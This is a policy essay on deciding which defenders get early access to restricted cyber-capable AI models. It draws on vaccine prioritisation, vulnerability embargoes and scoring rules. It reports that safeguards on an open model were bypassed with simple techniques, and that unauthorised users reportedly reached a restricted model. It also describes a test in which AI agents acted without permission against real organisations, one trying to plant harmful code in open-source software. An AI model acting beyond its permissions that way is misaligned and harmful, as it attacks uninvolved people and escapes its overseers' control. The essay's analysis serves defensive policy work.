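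*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) explains who should hear first in such cases. Manion worked at CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosures. The first to know are the companies that made the faulty part, here the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm. Next come companies whose products depend on it, such as Microsoft and Apple. In rare cases, large cloud providers and groups that protect critical infrastructure also get early notice. This order makes sense because a hospital that had heard about Meltdown in June 2017 could have done very little, while Intel could start work on a fix.

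The outer groups got late notice or none. CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public announcement. MeriTalk reported that only IBM had told the US government beforehand. But Intel had already told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to PubKGroup. Senator John Thune called the late and missing notices "a big mistake", CyberScoop reported. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, he and another committee chairman warned that late notice increases the danger for companies that must test patches thoroughly before installing them.

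Outside experts noticed that programmers were preparing unusual patches, and the companies announced the flaws on January 3, six days ahead of schedule. A Microsoft programme that warns governments five days before a scheduled disclosure would have warned them a day too late. Some of the patches were also faulty, including a Windows update that let any user take complete control of the computer.

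Manion still thought the process had been reasonably successful, though too concerned with secrecy. He preferred to tell more organisations and keep the details secret for a shorter time. He knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told, across 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That record is encouraging for wider AI access, although a tool that finds many flaws is more tempting to steal than the details of one.

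For cybersecurity, the embargo is a better guide to the first group than vaccine phases are, because it starts with the people who can make repairs. It is less useful after that, because an embargo concerns a known flaw, so it is fairly clear who has to fix it and when the work is done. A model can find flaws in almost anyone's software, including flaws its makers never expected, so it isn't obvious who should be in the group or when priority access should end. The embargo is also little help in biology, where usually no manufacturer can fix the problem.

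**Emergency use authorisation** lets the US Food and Drug Administration allow a medical product during an emergency before full approval. The agency can later revoke the authorisation, as it did in June 2020 for hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. The essay *The Emergency Use Authorization for Intelligence* (ope1, 2026) argues that the US government's handling of frontier models copies this system "word for word", with conditional access that officials can revoke.

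Emergency authorisation can help a company or government decide when to widen access to an AI model. It can start on limited evidence, come with conditions and change as evidence arrives, which suits a model that a company can switch off. But it does not help them decide whom to admit next, because an authorisation determines whether doctors may use a product at all. In the United States a different committee, ACIP, recommended who should get the vaccines first.

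### The principles that survive

The best-supported principle is to start with people whose work protects many others. Nurses were near the front of the vaccine queue for this reason, and the same reasoning supports early access for maintainers of widely used software and makers of industrial equipment. Unlike nurses receiving a vaccine, these groups also need enough staff to act on what they find with the tool and enough security to prevent its theft.

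The principle of helping the most vulnerable also still applies, mainly as a rule for sharing out scan results, money and engineers' time. A small water utility has a strong claim to all of these now, even if giving it a model that writes attacks is not yet safe. Being a frequent target adds to an organisation's need for help but never justifies direct access on its own.

Equal treatment within a group matters more for AI than it did for vaccines. When there were too few doses for a group, a lottery could fairly decide who waited. If a company is restricting AI access by choice, it should give two equally qualified firms access on the same day, and a lottery makes sense only when money or reviewers are short.

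Reciprocity does not carry over well to AI access. A researcher who has reported dangerous flaws for years deserves thanks. That record is good evidence of skill and honesty, so it is a reason to trust the researcher with a model, but it does not show that early access would protect many people.

Britain could set its vaccine order mostly by age, but AI access has no obvious equivalent. A company's size or number of users may indicate how many people a fix would reach, but it is a poor guide to how badly the company needs help or how safely it would keep the tool. Any order of AI access will therefore need at least three separate judgements, about benefit, need and danger.

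## How could an order of access be worked out?

AI policy researchers have worked out which kinds of user suit which models, and economists have worked out how to rank groups for a scarce vaccine. None of the main published methods ranks the would-be users of a dangerous AI model, but combining these two approaches gives a usable rule. Its results depend heavily on the chance of misuse, which nobody has measured well.

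### Matching the model to the defender

The most detailed method comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, which published *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) the year before Project Glasswing began. Its subject is differential access, which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer follows six steps:

1. Measure the model's cyber skills, and estimate what other people could build on top of them.
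2. Set a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source code.
3. List the defenders who could help to reach that goal, and assess each one.
4. Choose one of three approaches to access.
5. Plan the practical help, such as early access or engineering support.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

The three approaches run from open to nearly closed:

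| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk, such as skills that open models already have | Potentially everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Early access for many companies that build security products for the energy industry |
| Manage Access | Medium or higher risk | Vetted users, often in tiers | Authorised researchers can request exploits that the model refuses to write for others |
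| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as giving a criminal gang the skills of a state | A very small group | The model's owner runs simulated attacks for other organisations and reports the weaknesses |

Working out an order of access starts with rating the model's capability. *Asymmetry by Design* uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. Level 3 is the skill of a professional with three to ten years' experience. A developer should use the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level.

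The choice then also depends on the defender's criticality, which is how much other people rely on it, and its maturity, which is how well it protects itself and how readily it can put new tools to use. In general, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it, so one organisation can have access to a model that another does not.

*Asymmetry by Design* gives top priority to two kinds of critical organisation. The first, "keystone defenders" such as the makers of major operating systems, have the staff and security to use the tools well. The second, which include many power and water companies, are just as critical but lack the staff or security to do so. Independent security researchers and universities come next, because they are skilled but less critical. They are also numerous and hard to oversee, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities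 suddenly jumped.

*Asymmetry by Design* strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to defenders who meet a basic standard of security. If utilities would not meet that standard, developers should consider giving access to the businesses that protect them, such as equipment makers and firms that monitor industrial networks.

Defenders also differ in which capability would help them most. *Asymmetry by Design* compares five cyberattacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure, and poor configuration was the main weakness in all of them. The attackers who broke into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 didn't need a major software flaw because the company's remote login lacked a second sign-in step. A model that finds unknown flaws in source code would not have helped Colonial much, but a much weaker model that checks settings might have prevented the attack.

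Glasswing's first group looks much like the keystone list, which includes Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. These are obvious choices, so the resemblance does not show that Anthropic used the framework. The later decisions are harder, and the framework leaves a lot of them to judgement. It gives no weights for criticality and maturity, so two developers could follow it and still disagree about whether a bank should come before a maker of pump controllers.

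### Deciding by type of access

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) is an earlier proposal about what kind of access each group should have. Kembery and Reed argued that AI companies were making these choices in an ad hoc and opaque way. They pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

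The Access Assessment Matrix is a grid that pairs styles of access with groups of users. The styles might include chatting with a model, retraining it through the developer's servers, and downloading its weights. The groups might include government safety institutes, research organisations and the public. For each combination, the developer tests what the model can do with that style of access and estimates the group's skill, time, resources and goals.

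A hypothetical university laboratory might be allowed to retrain a model on the developer's servers but not to download it. Kembery and Reed recommend particular caution over irreversible access, such as downloadable weights.

They also want companies to commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing each style of access. A security firm could then see what it had to do to qualify, and outsiders could tell when a company broke its own rules. However, if three groups all pass the test for the same style of access, the matrix does not show which to serve first.

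### Scoring groups for a vaccine

Vaccine economics offers a way to rank groups. *An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization* (Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues, 2023) scores each group by the average social value of vaccinating one of its members. If the vaccine is free, the best policy in the paper's model is to vaccinate everyone in the highest-scoring group before starting on the next.

The score depends on what people would do without a vaccine. In the model, an unvaccinated person either takes precautions or carries on as usual. They value the lower health risk that comes with precautions at *h* and carrying on as usual at *v*, both in money. They choose whichever is worth more to them, but a vaccine would give them both. The vaccine is therefore worth (*v* + *h*) − max(*v*, *h*) to them, which equals the smaller of *v* and *h*.

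Vaccinating someone also benefits other people. If the person had been carrying on as usual, others are spared some infections, and if they had been staying at home, others benefit from their return to work or social life. The score multiplies the person's own gain by a welfare weight, which can be higher for people who are poor or especially important to the response, and then adds the gain to others.

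Here is a small example with invented numbers and a welfare weight of 1 for everyone:

| Person | Value of carrying on (*v*) | Health value of precautions (*h*) | Own gain | Others' gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on a COVID ward | 100 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Care-home resident who needs daily help | 200 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Retired person who can stay at home | 20 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

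The nurse comes first, but raising the resident's welfare weight to 1.5 would give the resident a score of 155 and move them ahead of the nurse. The retired person has as much to lose from infection as the resident but scores low because staying at home already protects them. Akbarpour and colleagues assume that precautions protect people as well as the vaccine does, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If people at home still caught the virus from visitors, the retired person should score higher.

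*Who Should Get Vaccines First?* (Weiss and Vellodi, 2021) also modelled how people respond to the danger. It gave the highest priority to people of intermediate vulnerability and more weight to exposure than to vulnerability. This is probably because the most vulnerable people take the most care, though care-home residents who cannot avoid contact are unable to protect themselves this way.

The same reasoning applies to AI access, where what matters is how much a defender's security would improve. A bank that already employs skilled testers might find many of its flaws without a restricted model. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone might find very few. The bank could have more to lose from an attack and still gain less from early access. (This application is an inference.)

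Akbarpour and colleagues also consider charging for vaccines. Prices can help when the people willing to pay the most are also those whose vaccination does the most good. In one of their examples, the planner vaccinates one group for free, sells doses to the people in a second group who are willing to pay the most, vaccinates a third group for free, and then vaccinates the rest of the second. Prices work badly for ride-share drivers, because the poorest drivers may be the most likely to keep working and the least able to pay.

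Prices would be an even worse guide for allocating dangerous AI than for allocating vaccines. A criminal gang might pay more for a hacking tool than a volunteer software maintainer could, so willingness to pay is weak evidence that a recipient is safe. An order of AI access also needs a term for the harm a recipient could do with the capability, which the vaccine model lacks.

### Setting shares aside

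A single ranking can leave some groups with nothing. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) describes how planners in Minnesota and New York considered giving key workers priority for ventilators, but abandoned the idea because those workers might have used most or all of the supply. With one list for every ventilator, the planners could only put key workers ahead of everyone or give them no priority.

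A reserve system divides the supply into shares, one for each category of people. The planner chooses the categories, how many units each gets, and who comes first within each. Many people qualify in more than one category, so the planner also has to decide which share to hand out first.

Suppose there are ten doses and 20 people ranked by medical risk, with people from a hard-hit district in places 2, 5, 9, 12, 14 and 16 (an invented example). A single list gives three doses to the district. Now reserve four of the ten for its residents:

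- If the planner hands out the reserved doses first, they go to places 2, 5, 9 and 12. The six open doses then go to people from elsewhere, so the district gets four.
- If the open doses go first, places 2 and 5 get theirs from the open share. The reserved doses then go to places 9, 12, 14 and 16, so the district gets six.

With a reserve of the same size, handing out the reserved doses first guarantees the district a minimum, while handing them out last gives it extra doses. A planner who announces a "40% reserve" without specifying the order has left an important decision open.

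These systems were also used in practice. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes how a collaborator suggested the idea to the National Academies' vaccine committee, which then recommended reserving 10% of doses for hard-hit areas. By May 2021, more than a dozen American states and other jurisdictions had used reserves. Massachusetts gave hard-hit communities an extra 20%, while Connecticut guaranteed socially vulnerable ones at least 25%. In one phase, Richmond and Henrico in Virginia reserved 50% of doses for people aged 65 and over, 23% for frontline workers, 23% for younger people with health conditions, and 4% for people still waiting from the first phase or living in shared care.

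An AI company could reserve shares of whatever is scarce, such as subsidies or staff time for reviewing applications, for different groups. Out of every 100 reviews, it might reserve 50 for maintainers of shared code, 30 for suppliers to hospitals and utilities, and 20 for small security firms and independent researchers. The small firms would then compete with one another instead of losing to larger companies such as Microsoft. The company could give unused reviews to the other groups, as Massachusetts did with a reserved share of antibody treatments.

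A reserve should not lower the security standard. In the system Pathak and colleagues describe, a reserved unit can go only to someone who is eligible for it. For AI access, a small firm with a reserved place would get a prompt review but not automatic approval.

Reserves suit aims that people cannot easily compare, such as helping poor districts and keeping hospitals open. Akbarpour and colleagues instead put every aim on one scale and maximise the total. Both methods require value judgements, because somebody has to choose the shares for the reserves or the weights for the single scale.

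### A simple scoring rule

The following rule is an illustration that combines these ideas. It adds the harm a group would avert for itself and for others, multiplies the total by the group's capacity to act, and subtracts the expected damage from misuse or a leak. It then divides the result by the cost of serving the group:

Score = [(harm averted for itself + harm averted for others) × capacity − chance of misuse or leak × damage] ÷ cost

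Capacity runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the possible benefit that a group could achieve with its present staff and systems. The table applies the rule to 100 typical members of each group. Every number is invented. Harm and cost are in millions of dollars, and one case of misuse or leaked access does $200 million of damage, whichever group it comes from:

| Group | Harm averted for itself | Harm averted for others | Capacity | Chance of misuse or leak | Cost | Score |
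|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | 5 | 95 | 0.8 | 10% | 2 | 30 |
| Banks | 50 | 20 | 0.9 | 5% | 2 | 26.5 |
| Independent researchers | 0 | 60 | 0.7 | 15% | 1 | 12 |
| Hospitals | 40 | 40 | 0.3 | 15% | 4 | −1.5 |
| The public | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 25% | 1 | −49 |

For the maintainers, multiplying the possible benefit of $100 million by a capacity of 0.8 gives $80 million. Subtracting $20 million for a 10% chance of $200 million in damage leaves $60 million. Dividing that by the cost of $2 million gives 30, so each dollar spent on maintainers averts $30 of harm on balance.

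The part of the rule before the division determines whether to admit a group at all. If it is negative, direct access does more harm than good, however little it costs to provide. The division by cost matters only when money or staff time is short. A company with enough money and staff to serve maintainers, banks and researchers together should admit all three at once.

Hospitals score below zero despite their great need, because they can act on few of the results and might leak the tool. Suppose a security company runs the model for them and helps with repairs. If this raises their capacity to 0.7, lowers the chance of a leak to 1% and raises the cost to 6, their score becomes 9. The net benefit is then $54 million, slightly more than the $53 million from serving the banks directly.

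Other changes also alter the order:

- If maintainers' capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.7, perhaps because volunteers cannot keep up with the reports, banks move into first place.
- If the damage from a leak rises above $280 million, independent researchers should no longer get direct access. Above $340 million, banks overtake maintainers.
- If automated checks cut the cost of serving researchers from 1 to 0.3, their score rises to 40 and they come first.
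- If the harm that hospitals avert counts double, for instance because their patients are poor, direct access for them scores 4.5 instead of −1.5.
- The public's score becomes positive only if the damage falls below $4 million, which would take much better safeguards or a model that added little to what attackers already had.

Such small changes can swap the top two, so a difference of a few points is not enough reason to delay either maintainers or banks. The public's low score is much less sensitive to these changes. Missing information also needs careful handling, because an AI company could repeat Stanford's mistake by treating a small firm's unmeasured capacity as zero.

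The scores should also change as more members join. The second hundred maintainers may scan much of the same code as the first hundred and so find fewer new flaws. Akbarpour and colleagues assume that each randomly chosen member of a group brings the same expected benefit. That assumption fits vaccination better than it fits people searching the same programs.

### The cost of admitting and refusing people

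If each member has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking its access, instead of the 1% assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 50 members, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. To keep the risk at 5% with 200 members, each member's chance would have to fall to about 0.026%.

If a leak would cause $200 million of harm, a 0.1% chance of one amounts to $200,000 of expected harm. An organisation that poses this risk but would avert only $50,000 of harm should not get direct access, even if it is honest and would use the model well. The calculation is rough because organisations often share contractors and login systems, so one break-in could expose several at once.

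The same method can be used to estimate how many honest applicants a check for deliberate misuse would reject. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the check stops 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the honest ones. It would stop nine malicious applicants and let one in. It would also reject about 500 honest applicants, who would make up more than 98% of the people it turned away.

The check refuses about 56 honest defenders for each attacker it stops, so it is worthwhile if the damage that attacker could do outweighs the benefit of serving those 56. That seems likely for a tool that can write attacks on power grids, but unlikely for one that only explains old flaws.

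As checks get stricter, the number of honest applicants refused for each additional attacker stopped rises quickly. Suppose a stricter version stops 99% of malicious applicants but rejects 20% of honest ones. It would refuse about 1,500 more honest people and let in an average of 0.1 attackers instead of one. That works out to about 1,665 more honest applicants refused for each additional attacker stopped.

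An appeal can let in many of the honest applicants whom the first check refused. If everyone who failed got a second, independent check of the same quality, only about 25 honest applicants would still be refused, but nearly one more attacker would get in. Repeating the same check would help much less, because an applicant without a recognised certificate would fail both times.

### How little is known about misuse

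Developers rarely know how much an AI model increases an attacker's chance of success. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests using the model's skill level as a stand-in for risk, because a full risk assessment would also have to consider attackers' resources, motives and costs. A high test score may overstate the danger if people cannot put the model's answers into practice.

A large randomised trial in biology found such a gap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, while the other could use only the internet.

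Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, AI could still have had a sizeable effect in either direction. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures.

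The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much of the work depended on manual skill.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. If a novice would otherwise have a 10% chance of success, the central estimate adds about 4 percentage points, the top of the range adds about 16, and the bottom takes away nearly 3. A developer using the top figure would estimate almost four times as much added risk as one using the central estimate.

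The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested models more than a year older than those now under restriction. Later models are much better at biology, and users have had time to learn how to work with them. The trial also tested novices, whereas a trained biologist might gain more from the same answers, or already know them. It therefore gives little reason to think today's models are safe for everyone, and it provides no figure for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory skills.

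The benefits of access are also uncertain. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that most cyber tests measure attacking skills and calls for more tests of defensive skills. A company could therefore overestimate the danger of giving access to a hospital's security team while having almost no evidence of how much the team would achieve with it.

This uncertainty greatly affects the score for independent researchers. The scoring table gave a group of 100 a 15% chance of misuse or a leak. If the true figure were 5%, their score would be 32, ahead of the maintainers. If it were 45%, their score would be −48, almost as low as the public's. For cases like this, Kembery and Reed suggest letting a group use the model for a sustained period through a secure, closely monitored connection. A company could start with a few dozen researchers and use what it learned to decide whether to admit the rest.

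## Does early access give defenders a head start, and when should it widen?

Early access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of less than five months. Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that Anthropic considers similarly capable. In that time defenders found many thousands of flaws. Companies with their own engineers could fix theirs quickly, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software fixed only a small share.

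### What the first groups found and fixed

Anthropic says that by May 22 its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two worst grades. Most had found hundreds each, and several told the company they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

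Outsiders cannot easily check the figure of 10,000. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws in total the partners had confirmed or fixed, or who had rated them. It held back most details because the industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* criticises the company for expecting people to trust it, and complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

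Anthropic has published much more about its own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the partners' work on their own code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
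| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November.

Most of the possible flaws are probably real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%, though the confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. The model's severity ratings are more doubtful. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed that 62% belonged in those grades. Maintainers seem to have been stricter. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

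If the partners' 10,000 flaws were overrated to the same degree, the true number would still be large, at about 6,000. It could be higher, because some partners may have checked their findings before counting them.

Garrity also found that, around the end of August, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its ledger of individual findings marked only 202 as fixed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates. The ledger does let outsiders check that nobody has changed a finding's details, because Anthropic publishes a hash (a code computed from those details) before revealing the finding, and outsiders can recompute it afterward.

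### Why repair sets the pace

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 more flaws a week to open-source maintainers, who patched about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. (This is a rough calculation. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports will turn out to be wrong.)

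Much of the work before a patch is released still depends on people. A security firm has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A stronger tool for finding flaws would be of little use to them unless it also helped with repairs. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches.

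A report can also become useless if it is delayed too long. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic told the maintainers about them. This suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, can find the same flaws.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the open-source rate. The flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix, but the comparison still suggests that having engineers who can change the code matters more than having the strongest model.

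A patch protects users only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use Mozilla's published fixes to attack Firefox before users received the update. The model succeeded against all six versions they tested, from September and October, but similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Mozilla was among the most successful early users of Mythos Preview, so even a strong repair team can lose part of its lead between writing a fix and delivering it. Both browsers now get weekly updates.

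### How long the head start lasts

In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

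Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind depend on which skills the tests measure. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks general ability across many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed both the general and the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the same model, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers its successor, GLM-5.3. For CAISI, the months in this table come from the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched:

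| Source | What it measured | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months on narrow tasks, 7 on simulated attacks |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

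General ability is therefore a poor guide to cyber ability and can mislead in either direction. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's longer figure does not necessarily mean the gap widened again, because AISI counts from one model's release to another's, while Epoch AI seems to count back from October. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That would be late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

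Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows why it matters to distinguish hacking ability from coding and agentic ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. But Kimi K3 was well behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never ran its own code on the target in 41 tests of turning a known flaw into a working attack, while the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 tests on average.

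Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only three months earlier. Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reported.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, on August 14, but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Lambert (2026), who generally defends open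 models, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, as he writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

The first Glasswing partners had about 20 weeks before a comparable open model became available, and the organisations that joined on June 2 had about 12. Most independent security researchers had no head start, because they could not apply for a Mythos model until October 6, more than five weeks after the open model became available. Companies had little warning that the period would be so short. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in under three.

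Closed models have moved ahead again since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. So each large jump in ability gives defenders with early access a new head start. Restricting the newest models may keep significant abilities from attackers, although restricting Mythos Preview no longer does.

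The value of defenders' lead depends on how fast AI cyber ability is improving. AISI measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the February rate, defenders with a six-month lead could use AI for tasks about 2.4 times as long as those open models can handle.

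### Leaks and accidents

Unauthorised access can end a head start early. A small group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on its launch day. As far as the reports show, the group did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Theft of the weights would be much worse, because nobody could take back the copies.

Authorised users can also lose control of a model. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst one, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

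This was an accident during approved testing, and no outsider gained access to the model. It still matters for deciding whom to admit, because checking a user's identity and intentions would not have prevented it. New users also need secure places to run these models, and AISI is better equipped for that than most hospitals or small security firms.

### Four possible triggers for wider access

A company could admit the next group when it has enough computing capacity, when defenders have patched the critical flaws, when its safeguards have passed tests, or when an equal capability is already public. Each trigger would have led to a different date for Mythos:

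| Trigger | When access would have widened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enough computing capacity | June 2026 | Takes no account of misuse |
| Critical flaws patched | Not by November, on any demanding target | Slow repairs make everyone else wait |
| Safeguards tested | June for a public version with most cyber work blocked | Does little for defenders who need the blocked functions |
| Equal capability public | Late August or September 2026 | The head start is already over |

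Computing capacity is a practical limit, much like the number of vaccine doses. Anthropic evidently had enough capacity by June, when it began selling Fable 5 to the public. A rule based on capacity alone would then have let everyone use the same model without its cyber safeguards.

**Patching** is an attractive trigger for wider access because the head start is meant for fixing flaws. But by May 22, maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 high or critical open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the rule had required 80%, the next group would have waited months through no fault of its own. The number of flaws to patch also grows as better models find more. Anthropic could avoid that problem by tracking a fixed list, such as the critical flaws it reported in May, and checking how many users had installed the patches.

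A low patching rate can still show what kind of help to offer next. When maintainers have more reports than they can handle, adding a hundred organisations that only look for flaws will make the queue longer, while adding a hundred that repair their own code won't.

Anthropic made safeguards its condition for a general release, and they allowed it to release Fable 5. That condition suits a public model, because strong safeguards limit what a malicious stranger can do with it, but vetted penetration testers need the functions that the safeguards block. A better test for them is whether they can protect their accounts, keep the model inside an isolated test system and let the company monitor its use.

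The clearest reason to stop restricting a model is that a publicly available model has become equally capable, because refusing defenders access then no longer keeps the capability from attackers. The comparison has to test the dangerous skill itself. In July, no open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at writing attacks, but Kimi K3's coding ability might have seemed a reason to widen access. A company that waited for an equally capable public model would also give later groups no head start, because attackers would already have the capability.

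A company can estimate the last useful date for admitting a group. Suppose vetting the group takes two weeks, scanning its code four, writing patches two, and getting users to install them four, for a total of 12 weeks. (The two weeks for patches is Anthropic's average for a serious flaw, and the other figures are invented.) With a head start of 20 weeks, the company has to admit the group by week 8, which is when Glasswing's second group joined. With a head start of only four months, the deadline would be about week 5.

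This suggests setting a date for each group in advance, based on cyber tests of how quickly open models are catching up. American states similarly opened vaccination to every adult ahead of a national deadline, while doses were still scarce. The company should postpone a group's date only if its members cannot meet the security requirements, and should bring the date forward if a strong open model arrives early. (This rule is an inference from the evidence above.)

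### When to withdraw access

A company should quickly suspend an account that suddenly starts attacking systems its owner has no permission to test. Suspicion is enough for a short suspension, because the company can restore access within hours if it was wrong. The company should be slower to remove an organisation permanently, which needs stronger evidence, such as deliberate misuse or repeated sharing of logins.

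Withdrawing a model from everyone is justified only if the danger applies to every group of users. A reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards would be a good reason to restrict the public version until Anthropic fixed the problem, but not to cut off vetted Mythos users, whose version already has the cyber safeguards lifted. Similarly, AISI's accident was a reason to stop the tests and isolate the agents, but it would be a weak reason to stop AISI from testing Mythos 5 again under better conditions.

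The case for withdrawing a model weakens once attackers have an alternative. If Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos Preview from every defender in September, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3. A company that withdraws a model should let honest users keep their reports and finish their repairs.

### Does restriction delay defenders more than attackers?

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence. Defenders follow the access rules, but criminals can use stolen accounts or other models. Restricting one model may also matter less than its maker believes. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

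Ee and Kraprayoon, who support a temporary restriction, accept that it also delays the benefits of new models and makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about them.

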